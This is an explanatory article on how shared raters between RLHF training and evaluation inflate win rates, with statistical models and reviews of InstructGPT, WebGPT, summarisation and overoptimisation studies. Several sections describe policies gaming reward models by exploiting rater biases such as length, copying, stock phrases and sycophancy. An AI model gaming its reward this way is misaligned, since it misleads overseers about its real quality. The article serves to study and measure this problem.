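# Measuring oversight methods when graders share the judgments used for training

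## Training feedback, grading and the ways they overlap

Developers train AI language models partly on judgments of the models' output. A person or another AI model compares two answers and picks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that was picked. Human feedback of this sort is one oversight method, meaning a procedure for judging or correcting a model's work. Other oversight methods have an AI write critiques of an answer, or have two AIs debate in front of a person. To find out whether an oversight method works, researchers usually turn to human raters again and count how often they prefer outputs from a model trained with the method to outputs from a baseline.

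The raters who score the finished model are often the people who supplied the training feedback, or people the developer chose and briefed in the same way. A higher score may then mean that the model improved, or that it learned what these raters like. Grader overlap means that training feedback and evaluation share any people, instructions, labels or systematic errors.

### From comparison to win rate

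The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then worked as labelers, people whose judgments go into training a model. For each prompt (a request to the model), a labeler ranked four to nine outputs, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

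OpenAI used those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts labelers' preferences. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction of 50 percent that a labeler will prefer y_w; a lead of 2 amounts to about 88 percent. Nothing in this formula refers to whether an answer was correct. Whatever reliably moves labelers' choices will raise r, whether that is accuracy, length or a confident tone.

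The last training step adjusts the policy, which is the model whose outputs are supposed to score well. An algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the average, over many prompts, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model replaces the labelers and does all the scoring at this stage. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same steps in general form and points out that because the reward model learns from human approval, a policy can exploit any difference between a good answer and one that people rate well.

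Graders come in once training is over. They are the people whose judgments score the finished model, and the usual summary of their work is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer its output to a baseline's. The company Cohere gave a clear recent account in its technical report *Command A* (2025). Each annotator saw one prompt and two answers in shuffled order, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and then marked a preference on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. Cohere computed

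win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

so that 50 percent means the two models are level. A full run covered about 800 prompts and drew on 65 annotators on average. After a final phase of training aimed at human preferences, Cohere's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 43.2 to 50.4 percent on general prompts and from 30.0 to 46.8 percent on code. The format is close to the one labelers use. As Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, points out, side-by-side choice serves both for collecting training data and for evaluating models.

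A win rate can rise while quality stays the same. In an invented example, a company trains a model to answer questions about household repairs. Its labelers tend to see an answer as more careful if it begins by restating the question, although the restatement adds nothing. The reward model learns this preference, and after training the policy restates every question. The advice has not changed, and the old and new versions are right on the same 70 of 100 test questions. Graders from the labelers' own team prefer the new version 60 times and the old one 30 times, with 10 ties. Counting ties as half a win, the new version's win rate is 65 percent. A second team that doesn't care about restatements splits 45 to 45 with 10 ties, for a win rate of 50 percent. The 15-point difference is home advantage, the extra score a model gets from the pool that trained it, compared with another pool.

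### Four kinds of overlap

The most obvious overlap occurs when the same people help train a model and grade it. Ouyang and colleagues hired their 40 contractors both to produce the training data and to carry out the main evaluations. The instructions changed from putting helpfulness first when judging training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, but the contractors' tastes stayed the same. The overlap can also arise through vendors that sell training data to AI developers and publish rankings of those developers' models, which Bansal and Maini (2025) examine in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. They worry that annotators form expectations about good answers while creating the data and then, in good faith, favor models that meet them.

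Using different people as graders leaves a second overlap if they are recruited, screened and instructed in the same way as the training labelers. OpenAI picked its labelers partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, which Casper and colleagues call a clear selection effect. For a side experiment, it also hired held-out labelers, who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test, so they shared only part of the selection process. Instructions can matter as much as selection. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. For example, its response to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility. A new grader with the same instructions would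 have reason to reward the hedging too.

Stronger evidence about instructions comes from a related task, in which crowdworkers write test questions instead of grading answers. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 language benchmarks and found that, on average, 73 percent of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed the same pattern of words. The workers copied that pattern into 59 percent of the training questions and 62 percent of the test questions. On seven of the benchmarks, models trained on the full data scored lower on test questions without the pattern than on those with it, by about 7 percent for smaller models and about 3 percent for larger ones. The inflation was modest and shrank with model size, but because it came from the instructions, replacing all the workers would not have removed it.

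A third kind of overlap is the reuse of labels. A developer may train a model on a set of comparisons and also score it on them, as some early projects did. Consumer products can easily blur the line between training and evaluation. Lambert notes that when a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the choice may feed future training or only measure the models, depending on the application. Reused labels carry over individual mistakes as well as the labelers' taste. If a labeler clicks the wrong button, that mistake affects both the training and the score, which wouldn't happen if the model were scored on a fresh set of labels.

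In the fourth kind, different people, recruited and instructed differently, make the same mistakes. Casper and colleagues observe that errors can correlate across annotators. For instance, raters who must choose text that satisfies certain constraints may come to favor evasive answers that avoid breaking any. The same survey cites an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Lambert puts flattery of the user's opinions in this class because it exploits weaknesses that labeling criteria seldom mention. A systematic error is a common bias when all the available rater groups share it, and a pool-specific bias when one group has it and others do not. In the repair example, restating the question exploited a pool-specific bias, which the second team exposed. If the second team had also taken restatement as a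 sign of care, both teams would have reported 65 percent and nobody would have noticed the bias.

### Why new test prompts do not help

To avoid inflated scores, machine-learning researchers normally test a model on material it did not see in training. OpenAI split its prompts by customer, so that test prompts came only from customers with no data in the training set. This guards against memorised answers to particular requests, but it does not address grader overlap. A reward model learns a rule about answers, and the policy applies that rule to any prompt, so a model that learns to restate every question will also restate the ones in the test set.

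Bansal and Maini list overlap in prompts and overlap in annotators as separate biases, and they tested annotator overlap without prompt overlap. They used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as stand-ins for two annotation companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and each set of answers was used to train a separate copy of a third model. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 queries from a different dataset. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51 percent of the time, while Claude preferred that same copy 39 percent of the time. Leaked prompts cannot explain this 12-point gap. However, the experiment does not show which judge was more accurate, and the copies were trained to imitate written answers, whereas RLHF trains on preferences.

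Earlier research on the people who write dataset questions reached a similar conclusion. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, re-divided three datasets so that nobody who wrote test questions had also written training questions. On one dataset, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split, and it fell for all five groups of unseen writers. On the other two, it fell in only about half the cases. To check whether the unseen writers wrote harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of one writer's questions into training. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so the model had lacked examples of the writer's habits. Accuracy barely changed on the third dataset, which had 380 writers, compared with 84 and 132 for the others. The researchers recommended keeping writers,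 as well as questions, separate between training and test sets. These results come from a 2018 model and concern question writers, so they don't provide an estimate for graders today.

### When overlap is an error

Whether this counts as bias depends on what the graders are supposed to measure. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates three roles annotators can play and argues that developers mix them up.

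On the view Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. If an annotator and a designer disagree, the designer is right by definition. Ouyang and colleagues openly took this view when they wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On the evidence view, annotators are informants about something that holds independently of them, either a fact, such as a safe dose of a drug, or what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a phrase offensive. Designers who ignore good informants are making a mistake. On the authority view, the annotators' preferences count because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and holds that they have this standing only if they are a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the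 developer consents to be bound by them.

Coyne's distinction is about training, but it also applies to grading. If the goal is to satisfy the raters' own preferences, the same raters can legitimately grade the result. A person who trains an assistant for private use should also grade it, and if that person likes having questions restated, the assistant should restate them. If the raters represent a wider public, their judgments have authority only where that public would share them. Grading by a second random sample of the public would show how much of the score depends on the particular people chosen. Under extension, the labelers are proxies for the designers, so their departures from the designers' views are errors, which the designers can look for by grading a sample themselves. Under evidence, the same raters are poor graders because they will probably repeat any mistakes they made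 in the training labels.

A single win rate usually mixes these cases. Coyne assigns tone mostly to extension, offensiveness to evidence about a community, medication doses to evidence about facts, and the handling of political controversy to authority. One answer can raise all four issues, and a grader who clicks "slightly better" combines them into one judgment. So the finding that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons is sound as a report on those labelers, but it doesn't establish that the model is more truthful, safer, or better for other users. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that the procedure aligned the model to a specific group of people, and they tested truthfulness separately.

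*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises doubt about even the legitimate case, because raters may have no real preference about boilerplate greetings and routine factual answers. In PRISM, a large collection of human ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received scores across the entire scale. If a rater is indifferent, small details such as order or layout can decide the choice, and a policy that learns them scores higher without satisfying anyone. Having raters judge the same items twice would show where this happens.

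### Independence as a matter of degree

One possible objection is that these requirements are impossible to meet because every grader uses judgment. Even experts share stylistic conventions, and people write the answer keys. On this view, if shared human judgment makes an evaluation invalid, then no evaluation is valid.

In psychological testing, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between two attempts by maximally different ones. They treated the two as regions on one continuum, because "Independence is, of course, a matter of degree". In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they included, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty, two different traits, correlated at 0.74. Courtesy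 as rated by classmates and courtesy as measured by a word-association test correlated at only 0.13. The low figure is partly due to the word test being unreliable, but the high one shows how much agreement a shared method can produce by itself. They also noted that what counts as bias depends on the tester's purpose, since a response habit that distorts one tester's measurement may be the trait another wants to study.

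On this view, a second grader is useful if its errors differ from those in the training labels, even if it still relies on judgment. Each shared element an evaluator removes rules out one explanation for a gain other than real improvement. Fresh labels remove repeated slips, new people remove the effects of personal taste, and a new vendor with new instructions removes the effects of screening and briefing. Bias common to all the graders remains after these changes, and agreement between graders cannot rule it out. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that two AI judges, models that score outputs in place of people, may agree because they reasoned separately, because both saw the benchmark in training, or because they inherited the same habits from a shared training process. Mixed panels of AI judges help somewhat. *Autonomous Research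 Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes the independence these panels provide as "real but partial" and limited by how much their members differ.

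## How optimisation turns a shared bias into a measured gain

In the household-repair example, the labelers' own team gave the new model a win rate 15 points higher than a second team did. The size of such an effect depends on how much of the variation in raters' scores comes from bias and how hard the developer optimises against those scores. A simple statistical model of a score relates these two factors.

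### The parts of a score

Suppose a rater gives an output the score

s = q + c + p + e

where q is the output's true quality, c is the common bias, p is the pool-specific bias, and e is label noise, meaning slips and moods that would come out differently if the rater judged again. Each term measures how far an output departs from the average for its prompt. The bias terms therefore describe features that some outputs have and others lack, such as length or a restated question. A flat error does no damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the outputs still rank exactly as true quality would rank them.

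The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n outputs for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the four parts are independent and each follows a normal distribution, then on average

rise in a part = rise in the score × (variance of the part / variance of the score)

An output that scores 2 points above average may owe this to quality, bias or luck. The best guess divides the 2 points among the parts according to how much each one usually varies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for a true reward X and an independent error Z. When both average zero,

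E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The effect is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Choosing the best of 16

If the variances are 1.0 for quality, 0.5 for common bias, 0.3 for pool-specific bias and 0.2 for noise, the score has a variance of 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning output scores about 2.50 points above average. Quality accounts for half of the score's variance, so it contributes half of this rise, or 1.25 points. Common bias contributes 0.62, pool-specific bias 0.37 and noise 0.25.

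Now the developer has the winning outputs graded again. Their true gain is still 1.25. If the same raters grade them, their old slips no longer count, and they record a gain of 2.25. If another pool grades them, the gain is 1.87. The new pool's own bias adds nothing on average, because the selection did not favor outputs that appeal to it.

The original raters overstate the improvement by 1.00 point, and switching to a different pool of raters removes only 0.37 of that, the home advantage. An experiment can estimate the home advantage by having two pools each train a model and then grade both models. The other 0.62 is bias common to both pools, so comparing their grades will not reveal it.

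Hiring more raters from the original pool does not remove the bias. If the developer averages enough of their ratings to eliminate the noise before selection, the score's variance falls to 1.8 and the winner scores 2.37 points above average, of which 1.32 is quality and 1.05 is bias. The outputs are slightly better than before because noise no longer affects the selection, but the bias has grown in the same proportion as the quality. Adding raters at the grading stage only gives a more precise estimate of quality plus bias.

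No number of pairwise votes can show how much of the annotators' shared preference is bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model each annotator as biased towards some attribute of an answer, such as length. They prove that the votes determine how biased the annotators are relative to one another, but not their average bias. If every annotator's bias rises by one unit and the attribute's real value falls by one unit, the predicted votes stay the same. Someone has to decide, on grounds other than the votes, how much of the preference counts as quality.

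The same researchers measured how a shared bias among annotators affects a trained policy. They simulated 60 annotators who tended to favor answers signed with a woman's name, picking them roughly 70 percent of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. They then trained the policy on comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The policy signed with women's and men's names equally often before training, and with women's names 96 percent of the time afterwards. With 227 real annotators, the same method lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (word fragments), though some of the added length may have been useful.

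### Stronger selection

The balance between quality and bias stays fixed in this model however many outputs the developer samples, but the amounts grow:

| Outputs sampled | Gain, same raters afresh | Gain, another pool | True gain | Overstatement by same raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 3.19 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 4.13 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 1.83 |

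In every row, the true gain is 56 percent of the gain the original raters report. The gap between the two curves widens from the first step, but quality never falls. A developer who saw only the raters' figures would correctly conclude that the model was improving but would overestimate the improvement.

Returns diminish quickly, because the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as about √(2 log n). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, build a theory of feedback training on this kind of selection. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

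σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2aM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and a is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the usual training penalty over the policy's own outputs. Once K exceeds about log(aM), further optimisation has no more information about quality to use.

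In one set of experiments, smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 labels supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The best gain they reached closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of labels, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. On either formula, a developer needs far more labels for each further gain. Because the large model provided both the labels and the final grades, its biases count as true reward in these results.

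### Why true quality can fall

Actual training often does worse than the table suggests. The classic evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who worked in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 family. Because human labels were too expensive to collect at every stage, they replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90 percent of these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. During optimisation, they tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

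The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how fast the returns erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it on runs up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more labels led to higher gold scores. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits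 direct preference methods, with an AI judge's win rates in place of gold scores.

Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors cannot produce such a peak, because true reward would then always rise with the proxy. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better among the labeled examples, the proxy learns to reward length without limit, and the policy keeps adding words after they stop helping.

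A small change to the best-of-16 example can make the true gain fall while the measured gain rises. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a stock phrase that adds 10 points to the raters' scores and nothing to quality. With 16 samples, the phrase hardly ever turns up, and the average true gain is 1.23. With 100 samples, the true gain reaches 1.61. With 1,000 samples, at least one output contains the phrase 63 percent of the time and wins because of it, whatever its quality, and the average true gain drops to 0.97. Between 100 and 1,000 samples, the gain measured by raters who like the phrase rises from about 3.8 to about 8.

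The same divergence has appeared in recent training runs with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward was a checklist of criteria for medical answers, and a separate medical test supplied the gold score. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. The checklist score then kept rising to 72 percent, while the gold score declined and was below its peak at step 600.

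*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell early in training while its proxy reward rose. At steps 15, 30 and 45, the reward was −0.35, −0.34 and −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50, 44 and 33 percent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model was 43 points less accurate than the model it started from. Its answers were also 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Anyone who judges legal answers by how professional they look would probably have rated the trained model as an improvement.

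### What a second reward model can catch

Gao and colleagues measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, which stands in for the labelers with all their biases. In the notation above, the gold score is q + c + p, so even the gold curve corresponds to the 2.25 in the example, not the 1.25. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, and they list this as its main limitation.

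One of their sample questions, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the problem. When a small proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Among 30,000 it picked one about potholes, which scored 0.55. The supposed ground truth thus rated a wrong answer above the right one. Scores for single questions are noisy, but an evaluation that relied on the gold model would have counted the pothole answer as an improvement.

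In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues ran a related test at Anthropic using human labels. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to this training than small ones.

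The researchers warned that the two reward models might fail in the same ways. In terms of the decomposition, the test would miss failures caused by c and p, which are present in both halves of the data because both came from the same crowdworkers with the same instructions. A split can expose labeling slips and errors in fitting one half. In the best-of-16 example, it would correct the gain from 2.50 to 2.25 and leave 1.00 point of inflation.

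Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of a later model from different points in training. The workers' preferences rose much less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training, and errors in the reward model probably contributed too. This comparison tests the reward model more strictly than a second reward model would, but it again relies on crowdworkers, so any taste they share with the labelers would still count in the model's favor.

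Collecting new labels during training has the same limit. If a developer divides training into k rounds and builds a new reward model for each, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that the final gold score rises by βd log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) support the general idea: overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and the improvement levelled off after three rounds. New labels correct the reward model where it misjudges what the labelers like, but if the labelers come from the same pool, each round's labels carry the same biases.

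### When the assumptions fail

The figures for the best of 16 depend on parts that are normal, independent and additive. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that needs none of this. Let g be any property of an output, such as agreement with a user's false belief. Best-of-n sampling changes the average of g by

n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

where U is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than the one in question. As n grows, Uⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero for all but the top-scoring outputs. A bias therefore matters to the extent that it is common among those outputs, and its overall variance may be a poor guide to that.

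To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. An average over all the questions could hide both changes.

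Independence fails when a bias goes together with quality. The rise in a part then depends on its covariance with the score, and the rule becomes

rise in a part = rise in the score × (covariance of the part with the score / variance of the score)

If longer answers also tend to be more complete, raters' preference for length does some good, and the example overstates the harm. If the features that raters overvalue are more common in bad answers, quality rises more slowly, and it falls from the start if the covariance between bias and quality is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of quality. The early decline in *Better Call Reward* would fit this pattern, though changes in the model during training could also explain it.

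Biases are also linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting for one shifts optimisation to the others. Ferrara and colleagues saw this with an existing length correction. At its published strength, it cut a small model's answers to 138 tokens, but 70 percent of them contained formatting marks, compared with 62 percent without the correction. An evaluator who checked only length would have thought the bias was gone.

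Noise may not be independent between raters either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can push raters' judgments in a consistent direction, and that raters who share those conditions will share the error. For example, if a whole team labels at the end of long shifts, the error from tiredness belongs in p rather than e, and averaging over the team will not remove it.

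The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, because selection compares only those answers. A rater's tendency to score all answers to hard questions low therefore has no effect on selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Under the normal model, selecting by a score captures a share of the possible gain equal to the within-prompt correlation, which would be 27 percent here. Landesberg measured 21 percent. An evaluator who used the overall correlation would have expected 47 percent.

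Finally, the variances change as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74 percent of the time on outputs from early models, but only 67 percent on outputs from later ones. One likely reason is that good answers differ less in quality than mediocre ones. Suppose the variance of quality in the best-of-16 example drops from 1.0 to 0.25 and the other variances stay the same. The original raters would then report a gain of 1.66, of which only 0.39, or 24 percent, would be real.

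## What changes when different people do the grading

Direct measurements of home advantage among human raters are rare, because few researchers have had two pools of people each train a model and then grade both models. Most of the human evidence comes from projects that brought in new graders for some other purpose, and often changed the instructions or the baseline at the same time. The earliest of these projects took place at OpenAI between 2019 and 2022. Their models are long obsolete, so they are now useful mainly for showing how the problem was discovered and what the researchers did about it.

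### Summaries made of copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers from the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices. Scale labelers also did the final evaluation, under the same instructions as in training. For each pair of models, three labelers voted on which model's summary was better for each of 1,024 articles or posts.

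On Reddit posts, the graders preferred the model's summary to the poster's own 96 percent of the time. On news articles, they preferred it to the reference summary 84 percent of the time. These rates are poor evidence that the model, a small one from 2019, summarised far better than people did, because it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news.

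The graders liked copied text whether or not it came from a trained model. Lead-3, a much simpler method that uses no feedback, copies the first three sentences of the source. The graders preferred it to the human summaries 97 percent of the time on Reddit and 89 percent of the time on news, and somewhat preferred it to the trained model. Almost any method that copied would probably have scored well with these graders, so the trained model's 96 percent is weak evidence that it had learned to summarise.

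Labelers preferred copied text partly because it was accurate. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per model from each of the two datasets. They found 26 and 29 accurate summaries from the trained model, against 8 and 19 from a model that had learned by imitating human summaries. But accuracy does not explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers worked quickly by looking mainly for copying, which is easy to check against the source.

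The agreement figures are loosely consistent with this suspicion. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61 percent of the time and two labelers did so 46 percent of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38 percent of the time (chance would give 25 percent). Labelers with their own standard would produce this pattern. But the 38 percent figure has a margin of error of 5 points, and the paper's main text gives 46 percent for the same quantity, apparently by mistake. On a separate task, continuing a story in a cheerful tone, labelers agreed with researchers slightly more than with one another.

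Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have Scale's workers grade a model that Scale's workers had trained, since a good result shows only that the model fits those workers' judgments. They published sample outputs so that readers could decide for themselves. They also graded outputs routinely during the project, but they felt uneasy about reporting their own ratings and did so only for the accuracy check.

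To track progress, the researchers regularly had labelers compare the current model with the starting model, then added these comparisons to the reward model's training data. They measured progress with each comparison before training on it, so the estimates were not obviously circular. Still, later versions of the model had learned from every earlier evaluation. The final evaluation used new comparisons, so reusing labels probably mattered much less than sharing a workforce between training and evaluation.

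### Labelers trained to agree with the researchers

OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was partly a response to this failure. The researchers stopped feeding labels into training as they arrived and instead collected them in large batches, which left time to catch bad work. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and gave them paid training that showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept only the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Afterwards they answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

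Stiennon and colleagues also changed the task by requiring labelers to write down what each summary seemed to mean, without having seen the post, before comparing the two. They introduced this step to expose ambiguity, but it must also have made it harder to judge a summary just by looking for copied sentences.

Simple copying methods did poorly with the new labelers on Reddit posts, where Scale's graders had preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, to the human summaries 97 percent of the time. This is perhaps the largest reversal in the human evidence, but the graders were not the only difference. Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the posts for quality and kept only those with human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so the references may have been better. On news articles, the new labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary. The researchers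 checked this by hand and mostly agreed with them, which suggests that some of the earlier preference for copying was sound.

On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. The same pool of labelers supplied both the training data and the final grades. They preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones roughly 70 percent of the time, but the model had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65 percent. Length also accounted for about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers could measure this bias with the same graders because they already suspected that length affected the grades.

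Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". Agreement with the researchers was the right test for that goal, which Coyne would call extension, but it does not show that other readers would like the summaries as much. The labelers had learned the researchers' standard and kept their jobs partly by applying it. Discussion can also greatly increase agreement. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65 to 80 percent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed.

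The team also checked whether the labelers' standards drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between the same baseline model and the human summaries, and the baseline's win rate stayed roughly constant. A gradual change in the labelers' taste therefore probably doesn't explain the model's gains. This check would not have detected a taste the labelers held from the beginning.

### Two win rates for WebGPT

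OpenAI brought in new graders for its next question-answering system. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of how to research and answer a question, and about 21,500 comparisons between model answers. The strongest version generated 64 answers to each question and selected the one its reward model scored highest (best-of-64 sampling).

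Nakano and colleagues evaluated this version in two ways. In the first, graders followed the procedure used to collect training comparisons and compared the model's answers with answers that the human demonstrators had written using the same browser. The model's win rate was 56 percent. In the second, graders compared its answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, and its win rate was 69 percent. For this second test, the researchers worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users care about, so they hired new contractors who did not know those criteria and gave them minimal instructions. They also removed all citations and references from the model's answers.

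The model did better with the new contractors, but the opponent changed along with the graders, so the two figures don't show whether the model had a home advantage. If the original graders would have preferred the model to the Reddit answers 80 percent of the time, the new contractors' 69 percent would point to a home advantage of 11 points. If the original graders would have preferred it 60 percent of the time, the home advantage would be minus 9 points. The published results are compatible with both. Having the original graders compare the same stripped answers with the same Reddit answers would have mostly settled the question, though the difference in instructions would remain.

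Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56 percent. They argue that graders can hardly check facts without references, and that nobody knows what criteria graders apply when instructions are minimal. The Reddit answers also differed in style from the model's, so graders could tell the two apart, and many questions on the forum had attracted only a few low-effort replies. These are good reasons, but the new contractors were more independent of the training, even though they had less information to judge by. Part of their 69 percent may reflect weak Reddit answers.

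The team had also collected many evaluation comparisons to choose between settings, and added them to the reward model's training data so as not to waste them. It trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and used 5,500 only for evaluation. Both win rates come from separate test questions, so this reuse would have affected decisions during development more than the headline results.

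### Held-out labelers and InstructGPT

In a more direct test, Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 InstructGPT project had the held-out labelers grade the same range of models as the training labelers. The training labelers had preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and the held-out labelers preferred it at about the same rate and ranked the models similarly. The held-out labelers were not careless, since they agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the training labelers.

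The researchers also tested whether a reward model can predict the choices of people it has not learned from. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6 percent for the others. Guessing would give 50 percent, so accuracy above chance fell by one eighth, from 22.4 points to 19.6. If the models had learned mainly individual quirks, their accuracy on new people would have dropped much closer to 50 percent.

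Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT was not simply overfitting to its training labelers, and these results do make it unlikely that the model succeeded by catering to the personal tastes of some 40 people. But the labelers could have shared either good judgment or a taste that came from how they were selected and briefed. Everyone in the five-group test had passed the same screening and worked for the same researchers, so any taste that came from screening or briefing would also have helped the reward model predict the unseen group's preferences.

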